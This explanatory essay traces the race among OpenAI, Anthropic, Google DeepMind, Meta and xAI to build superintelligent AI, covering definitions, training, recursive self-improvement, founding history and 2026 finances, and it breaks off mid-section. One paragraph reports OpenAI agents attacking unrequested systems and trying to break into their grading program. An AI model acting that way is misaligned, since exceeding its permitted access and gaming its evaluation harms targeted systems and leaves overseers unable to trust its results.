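# The race to build superintelligent AI: who is competing, when they expect it, and what is at stake

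## What is superintelligence, and what counts as a race?

The race to build superintelligent AI is a competition among a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, to build artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability. The best-known Western entrants are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Several leaders of these companies expect enormous benefits and also warn of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and lists bioterrorism and humans losing control of AI systems among the risks.

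### AGI and superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with people and judging wisely to doing original science. A machine that excels only at exams therefore doesn't qualify. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it runs on one computer, a network of computers, or something else, such as cultured brain tissue.

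The breadth is what makes this demanding. Wikipedia gives the chess program Fritz as an example of something that falls short: it can be far better than people at chess and still be useless at everything else. Companies fall short too, on Bostrom's account. A large company can do things that no single person can, but it isn't an intellect, and at many tasks it does worse than one human brain. (His example is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".)

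Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It roughly means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, but each developer defines it differently. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in a profile that Mint carried in October 2026 that he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

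In the autumn of 2026, these definitions led AI leaders to different public conclusions about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The next month, Hassabis estimated that AGI was two to three years away.

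Both men could be right. A system might handle email, spreadsheets and software projects better than most employees do, yet retain nothing from last week's work and never have been able to come up with general relativity. That system might well be AGI by the Charter's definition, which considers only whether the work gets done, but it plainly isn't by Hassabis's. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he listed shortcomings of this kind in an April 2026 interview, saying that models didn't go on learning from experience, lost track of details over long tasks, and made elementary reasoning mistakes even while doing difficult mathematics.

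I say "might well be" of no particular model.

Even the Charter's wording is ambiguous, since its test is much harder to meet if economically valuable work includes nursing and plumbing as well as desk jobs. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ties AGI most closely to a machine's ability to invent new things, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, estimated the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI, but notes that no scale exists for checking that figure.

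The definition of AGI used to have financial consequences. Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, whose revisions the software developer Simon Willison (2026) has traced, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived or through 2030, whichever came first. AGI's role in the contract ended in April 2026. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it. They have a good case against treating AGI as a finish line, but a weaker one against the view that AI systems are getting more capable, which can be measured without the term.

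Some leaders now talk about superintelligence instead of AGI. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". TechRadar contrasts that claim with his more subdued statements since.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Underneath, it is a neural network: layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers don't write its abilities in by hand. They run a training procedure that adjusts the connections, over and over, so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, break the process into six stages, of which three matter most here:

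1. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and learns to predict them, picking up general knowledge on the way. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
2. Reinforcement learning comes next, usually alongside further training on selected examples. The developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes people do the judging; in mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer automatically.
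3. Deployment puts the model to work, typically inside a product that adds a chat window, web access and safety filters. A company can also deploy a model only among its own staff, so the strongest model in existence may be one that the public has never used.

Developers also try to make the model reliably pursue what they intend, which is the problem of alignment. A model can be capable without being aligned. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models set up to act on their own with software tools) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worries about a swarm that is equally misaligned but more capable.

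The main physical constraint on all this is compute, the computing power a company uses to train and run its models. Training takes a lot of it, and so does answering customers, especially since newer models work through many intermediate steps before they reply. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company wouldn't have enough compute for even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The company had already shut down video generation.

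The next constraint is money to pay for compute. Bengio and colleagues count hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment across the industry. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concedes that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and defends the purchases as a route to universal prosperity. Developers also need people, because reinforcement learning and data preparation still take a lot of human labour, some of it routine labelling and some of it research that few people know how to do. Without someone who can design a good training run, even a company with plenty of chips will mostly spend its money on runs that fail.

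### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. This idea is important to the race because AI development depends on skilled researchers, and their supply would stop being a limit if AI could do their work.

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave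 human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in the Bookmate extract from Bostrom's later book. People who quote Good often omit this condition, which describes the alignment problem decades before there were any systems to align.

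Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. That forecast was wrong, which counts more against his timing than his reasoning. But his reasoning also has a gap, because machines that can design better machines needn't produce an *explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, recast the question as one about the returns on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

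Suppose each round of improvement is half as large as the one before. Then the gains never add up to more than twice the first round, and progress stalls. If every round is the same size, progress is steady. If each round is 20% larger than the last, the eleventh is about six times the size of the first, and growth continues until something else runs out, such as chips, electricity or time for experiments. Good's argument doesn't establish which of these cases is real. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider a slowdown, continued progress at recent rates and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

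It also matters a great deal whether any humans are still involved. In partial self-improvement, AI helps human researchers by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas, while people choose the direction and check the results. In full self-improvement, no human takes part. If AI took over half the work on a project and did it instantly, the project would still take half as long as before, because people would have to do the rest. If AI took over 90%, it would take a tenth as long. Human working speed limits the project until AI takes over the last piece of work, and at that point people are also no longer in a position to notice that something has gone wrong.

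An automated AI researcher, a system that can carry out AI research projects without human help, would come close to the full form of recursive self-improvement. Building one is among OpenAI's research goals. Amodei says that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, and he seems to be describing the partial form, AI's "growing ability" to build its successors.

### Three races

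People use "the AI race" for at least three different competitions, and they don't always notice when they switch.

One kind of race is commercial. Companies compete for customers, and there's no finish line. A company can win business this month and lose it the next, and second place can be very profitable. This competition can lower safety standards, as when a company cuts testing to release a product sooner. People call this a race to the bottom. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to start a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer.

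Another kind of race is to be first to reach a capability threshold, such as AGI, superintelligence or full self-improvement. In its Charter, OpenAI expresses concern about this kind, saying that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

The third is rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic are on the same side in this rivalry. Amodei is referring to it when he says he wants to slow down without giving up the United States' lead, and he mentions commercial advantage separately.

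The difference matters in practice. If OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to delay their next big training runs by six months, neither would lose ground to the other in sales or capability, but a Chinese developer that kept going would gain six months on both. Amodei's proposal makes the same distinction, with one step for companies in democratic countries and another for agreements with authoritarian governments.

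The threshold competition attracts the most dramatic claims, but its existence is also the easiest to doubt. It is a real race only if there is a prize for being first. Good's argument suggests one possible prize, because if AI improves itself fast enough, a small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If AI doesn't improve that fast, coming second might matter very little. Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he once predicted, according to Fortune (2026). If AGI arrives gradually, it is hard to say who reached it first. Hassabis, asked what it would take to win, answered that winning means bringing AGI into the world safely for everyone's benefit. By that definition, several companies could win together.

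A race also requires rivals to be close behind. A developer can spend six months on extra safety tests and still arrive first if it leads by three years, but not if it leads by three months. Leads may be hard to keep because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation helps others catch up cheaply, though it can't push the frontier forward by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy.

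A race also requires a tradeoff between speed and safety. If the fastest way to build superintelligence were also the safest, people outside the companies would have little reason to care who was hurrying. The worry is that developers move faster by spending less time on testing and alignment. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

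A company that believes the winner will take everything has the same reason to cut corners whether or not it is right. OpenAI's Charter addresses this situation by promising that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Hassabis's forecast is not far from that, but it concerns AGI as he defines it, and OpenAI's president thinks his own company has already reached AGI.

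## How did the race begin?

Some laboratories in the race were founded because their founders didn't trust whoever was ahead, and people often explain the whole race this way. Distrust explains OpenAI's founding in 2015 well, xAI's in 2023 fairly well, and Anthropic's and Safe Superintelligence's only partly. It doesn't explain DeepMind, which had nobody ahead of it, or Meta's superintelligence laboratory, which was mostly an attempt to catch up.

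### DeepMind and its first rival

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, after a career in video games and a doctorate in neuroscience. He told Mint sixteen years later that his plan was to "solve intelligence" and then "solve everything else", by which he chiefly meant science. A founder's recollections are likely to be flattering, but hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI in 2010, so he had few competitors to distrust.

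Google bought DeepMind, the best-known AGI laboratory, for $650 million in 2014. One of the world's richest companies was now paying for the laboratory's computers, which worried some outsiders.

One of them was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. On May 25, 2015, he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December.

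This exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. Both sides chose emails to win an argument, and some important conversations didn't happen over email. Altman told Musk in 2018 that he'd rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in writing. So the collection is good evidence of what the founders told each other, but weaker evidence of what they privately wanted.

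The emails are consistent about Google, though. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted to respond by hiring better people. Hiring had already turned into a bidding war. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the new team "massive counteroffers", and proposed raises of $100,000 to $200,000 each. The founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day.

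The founders' other remedy was to spread the technology widely, so that no single owner could dominate. Within weeks, in January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in court filings warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, partly agreed. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant sharing the benefits of AI, not necessarily the science. He added that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime.

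### The fight over control of OpenAI

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more compute than donations would buy. In July Sutskever estimated that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (the chips that train neural networks) and guessed that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders began planning a for-profit company that could raise the money, and then had to decide who would run it.

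Musk wanted a majority of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter of the board's votes as it grew. Sutskever and Greg Brockman nearly accepted. Then, on September 20, 2017, they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The plan, they told Musk, gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he himself feared Hassabis could create one. (Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* attributes the dictatorship phrase to Musk, but the words are Sutskever and Brockman's description of his view, which they said they shared.)

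In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgment, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and that they could either leave or carry on as a nonprofit.

Within two years, people who had come together over the danger of one man controlling AGI at Google were worrying about the same danger in their own company. If distrust drives the founding of new laboratories, it can evidently arise even when no rival is ahead.

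Judging by the emails, Musk left more out of concern about losing to Google than about safety. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", and Musk agreed that nothing else could hope to compete. He left the board that February. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Altman had sent Musk the draft announcement beforehand, which weakened Musk's case in court seven years later.

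### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk's departure. Brockman had told Musk in January that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI must not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the Charter, this became a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical condition would be that the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

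OpenAI's promise to stand aside for a rival is unusual for a company and hard to enforce. OpenAI doesn't say in the Charter who judges whether the rival shares its values, or who estimates the rival's chances. The rival also has to be ahead, which companies rarely believe of their competitors. And the clause works best when there are only two competitors. If OpenAI had stood aside for one laboratory while four others carried on, the race would have continued at much the same pace.

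OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to merging with a rival in November 2023, when its board fired Altman and then approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger, according to a person with direct knowledge cited in Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. An OpenAI founder later discussed the talks in a deposition, as reported in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. But the board was trying to resolve a leadership crisis, and there is no public sign that it thought Anthropic was two years from AGI. Altman returned within days, and the companies did not merge.

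OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, but Altman left it out of the principles he published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may be right in practice, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman comes closest to the promise in the new principles when he expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but this is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. By November 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers must go on competing while they agree on common safety standards.

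### Anthropic

Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. If the chain of distrust were a complete explanation, this would be its clearest example, since a group of safety-minded researchers left the leading laboratory and set up a competitor.

Amodei (2026), one of the founders, gives a more guarded account of Anthropic's origins in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which doesn't mention a falling-out with OpenAI. He traces the company to a theory that a careful developer at the frontier can get others to adopt its standards. As a small example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies tend to become much more interested in that practice.

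That account leaves out old quarrels, as you might expect from a chief executive defending his company's strategy. Amodei was a little more open with the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, when he said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it's better to take people you trust and pursue your own. His wording suggests he didn't fully trust the people he was leaving. But distrust explains only why the group left. You also need the theory to explain why they built a competitor instead of going to a university or a safety institute.

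Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. This seems truer of the years after 2022 than of Anthropic's beginnings. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude after publicly available models, mainly ChatGPT, had narrowed the gap.

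### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". The technology did not greatly surprise specialists. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the neural-network design ChatGPT relied on, and Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, which it had kept from the general public. That December, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation, CNBC reported.

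The demand for ChatGPT was a surprise. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Laboratories had previously lost very little by holding back a chatbot, but now they risked losing customers. For Google, the threatened business was search, which paid for nearly everything else. By the end of December, The New York Times had reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

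Microsoft, which had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023 and put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, in February. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before the Bing launch. Bard's promotional material contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. According to a rumour that Sutskever passed on in 2017, the two groups had even competed for computers.

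OpenAI changed as well. In the 2019 announcement, it had said it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". Four years later it was selling subscriptions to one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Until then, the contest to reach AGI had been fairly separate from the one for customers, but from 2023 the same models served both. I think this did more than the founding of any lab to turn a handful of wary laboratories into competitors in a race.

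### The pause letter and xAI

The first organised attempt to slow the race came within four months, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then check. The letter quoted OpenAI's remark from a month earlier that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training new systems, and argued that this point had already arrived.

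More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, so the letter probably wasn't the reason. Google announced in May, before the six months were up, that it was training its next model, Gemini.

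The letter did better at getting attention. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It's unclear how much the letter influenced them. The statement committed them to nothing, unlike the letter, which had asked them to stop and which none of them had signed.

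Musk's signature is also awkward because he had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter. He did distrust the leaders. He had been attacking OpenAI in public for becoming a profit-seeking company close to Microsoft, and he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that April that he wanted to build a "truth-seeking" alternative. But the emails show that he had wanted control of a major AI effort since at least 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no product. It's difficult to say how far he was motivated by fear of what others would do with AGI, and how far by wanting to build it himself.

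Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" to which he had given $38 million. In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow down a competitor, which Musk denied. He promised to appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal that summer, but it was in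 a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Sutskever was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in November 2023. He soon said he regretted his part in the firing, and he left the company in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would sell nothing until it had built its only product, a safe superintelligence, so that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

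They named no rival, but the description reads like a list of things OpenAI no longer was. Sutskever's doubts about Altman were also on record from 2017, but he stayed for almost seven more years. Distrust of Altman alone therefore seems unlikely to explain his departure, especially since the commercial pressure was newer.

The name of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, also reflected a shift in ambition from AGI to superintelligence. OpenAI's Charter concerns AGI, but in January 2025 Altman wrote in an essay called *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and was beginning to aim beyond that, for superintelligence. OpenAI was now treating its founding goal as an engineering problem it knew how to solve, though Altman was not announcing that AGI had arrived.

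In 2016, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and said that machines wouldn't be superhuman "unless we really mess something up", according to a New York Times journalist's message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By July 2025 he had taken up the same goal, and published a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, saying that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have their own. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work.

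The order of events suggests that Meta had a simpler motive than distrust of the leaders, although that contrast does sound like distrust. Meta had run an AI research laboratory since 2013. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed many developers. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, at the end of that month, a month before the essay appeared.

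Zuckerberg was recruiting from his competitors before he announced the division. Altman said in June that Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, and that offers of that size went to a few senior people and weren't simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years. OpenAI's research head, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was reviewing its pay. Altman had done much the same in 2015, when he heard that DeepMind was trying to hire his team.

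Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, according to CNBC. Sutskever turned Meta down, but Gross, his co-founder and the company's chief executive, left for Meta.

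## Which American companies are competing?

By December 2026, five American companies were training frontier models and could afford to continue: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's xAI in February. All the money OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute comes from customers and investors. The other three can also draw on older businesses, mostly advertising at Google and Meta and satellite internet at SpaceX. Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and a start-up called Thinking Machines are trying to join them.

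| Company | Stated goal | Who controls it | Money | Compute | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, faster economy, "personal AGI" | Nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Third-quarter revenue about $10 billion, adjusted operating loss $10.9 billion (press reports); $1.25 trillion valuation (unnamed sources) | Mostly rented | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
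| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", made safely | Public shareholders, with a trust that has a say over the board | Third-quarter revenue $17 billion; valuation about $1.5 trillion at listing | Mostly rented, partly from rivals | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | "Solve intelligence"; AGI | Alphabet, through its two founders' votes | Alphabet's 2026 capital spending about $205 billion | Own data centres and chips, plus some rented | Gemini 4 Neon |
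| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Mark Zuckerberg | 2025 revenue about $201 billion | Mostly its own | Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Understand the universe | Elon Musk | AI segment's third-quarter revenue $7.6 billion, capital spending $16.4 billion | Its own, much of it rented out | Grok 4.6 |

### What they say they are building

Meta and Microsoft both pair the word "superintelligence" with an adjective that makes it sound friendlier. Zuckerberg used "personal superintelligence" for Meta's version in a 2025 essay. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, introduced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 to mean advanced AI that always serves people. Ilya Sutskever named his company Safe Superintelligence, and SpaceX has renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence", as Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first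 operating profit as public company*.

OpenAI writes about AGI in some documents and superintelligence in others. *Built for broad benefit*, the company's June 2026 plan (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), discusses AGI throughout and never mentions superintelligence. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The press knew the plan as "Built to benefit everyone".) But the company's later statement on keeping people in control is mainly about superintelligence. In that statement, OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and says it would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future.

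Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly avoid the word "superintelligence" when they describe their goals. DeepMind's old slogan, "solve intelligence", doesn't specify a level of ability. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, says AGI is still its guiding ambition, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". When the company went public in November, he spoke of "the advent of machine intelligence", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

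Companies that avoid the word "superintelligence" may still be aiming for it. Anthropic avoids the word, but in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Microsoft uses the word for systems that may not meet that definition. Suleyman wants them to stay within limits and tend to specialise, for example in medical diagnosis, and a superhuman diagnostician would be too narrow to qualify.

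### OpenAI

Altman and Pachocki list three goals in the June plan: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

The automated researcher matters most to the race because Altman and Pachocki expect AI's work on AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its human staff. OpenAI planned to build a "research intern" first. According to *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, Pachocki distinguishes the intern from the full researcher by how long each can work on its own rather than how clever it is.

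Altman and Pachocki justify this goal partly on safety grounds. They argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people won't make enough progress on it without AI that can test ideas and find mistakes. They may be right, but a system that can do alignment research can presumably also make models more capable, and the plan doesn't commit OpenAI to any split between the two kinds of work. They also call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, and say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

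The economic goal is to speed up science and raise productivity, with the gains widely shared. Altman had already said in 2025 that the personal AGI would help people at work and at home through ChatGPT, OpenAI's own web browser and future devices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has appointed the board of the for-profit business. The foundation owned about 26% of the business at the time and Microsoft about 27%, but both stakes have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock. The board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 suggests that the power to appoint directors gives less control than it appears to when staff and investors side with the chief executive.

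OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from press reports. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares. Even without that pay, OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. The company told investors that this was 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion.

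OpenAI covers its losses by selling shares. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In September, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. In November OpenAI raised $15 billion, half the amount it had first sought, according to unnamed sources cited by the American broadcaster CNBC. The valuation was $1.25 trillion, closer to the investors' figure than to OpenAI's. Mesazhi's *OpenAI arrin vlerësimin marramendës prej 1.25 trilion dollarësh* relays a Bloomberg account that gives the same valuation but puts the amount raised so far at $11 billion, in a round that might reach $20 billion.

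OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on the day it published its June plan, and its president, Greg Brockman, has said it would be ready to list by 2027. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an unnamed Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year. Since $10 billion a quarter is only $40 billion a year, the $50 billion figure requires fast growth late in the quarter or after it. OpenAI attributed that growth to GPT-6 Astra, its September model.

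OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others. In November 2025 Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Given its losses, OpenAI can meet them only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep funding it.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for hard problems and professional programming, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for heavy use (Elbadil, 2026). On December 1 Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard, 2026). He was there to announce a wider partnership with Amazon, so his claim reads more as a sales pitch than as evidence of the models' ability.

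OpenAI's great strength is its audience. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and a new model reaches them without their having to switch providers. OpenAI's main weakness is that more than nine in ten of those users pay nothing, while every answer costs the company money.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sells similar products to OpenAI but has sounder finances. Outsiders can also see those finances more clearly, because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before listing on November 19. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By October 31 its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month earlier. It had adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of the year, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion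 a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Reports of how much Anthropic raised differ mainly because they count different things:

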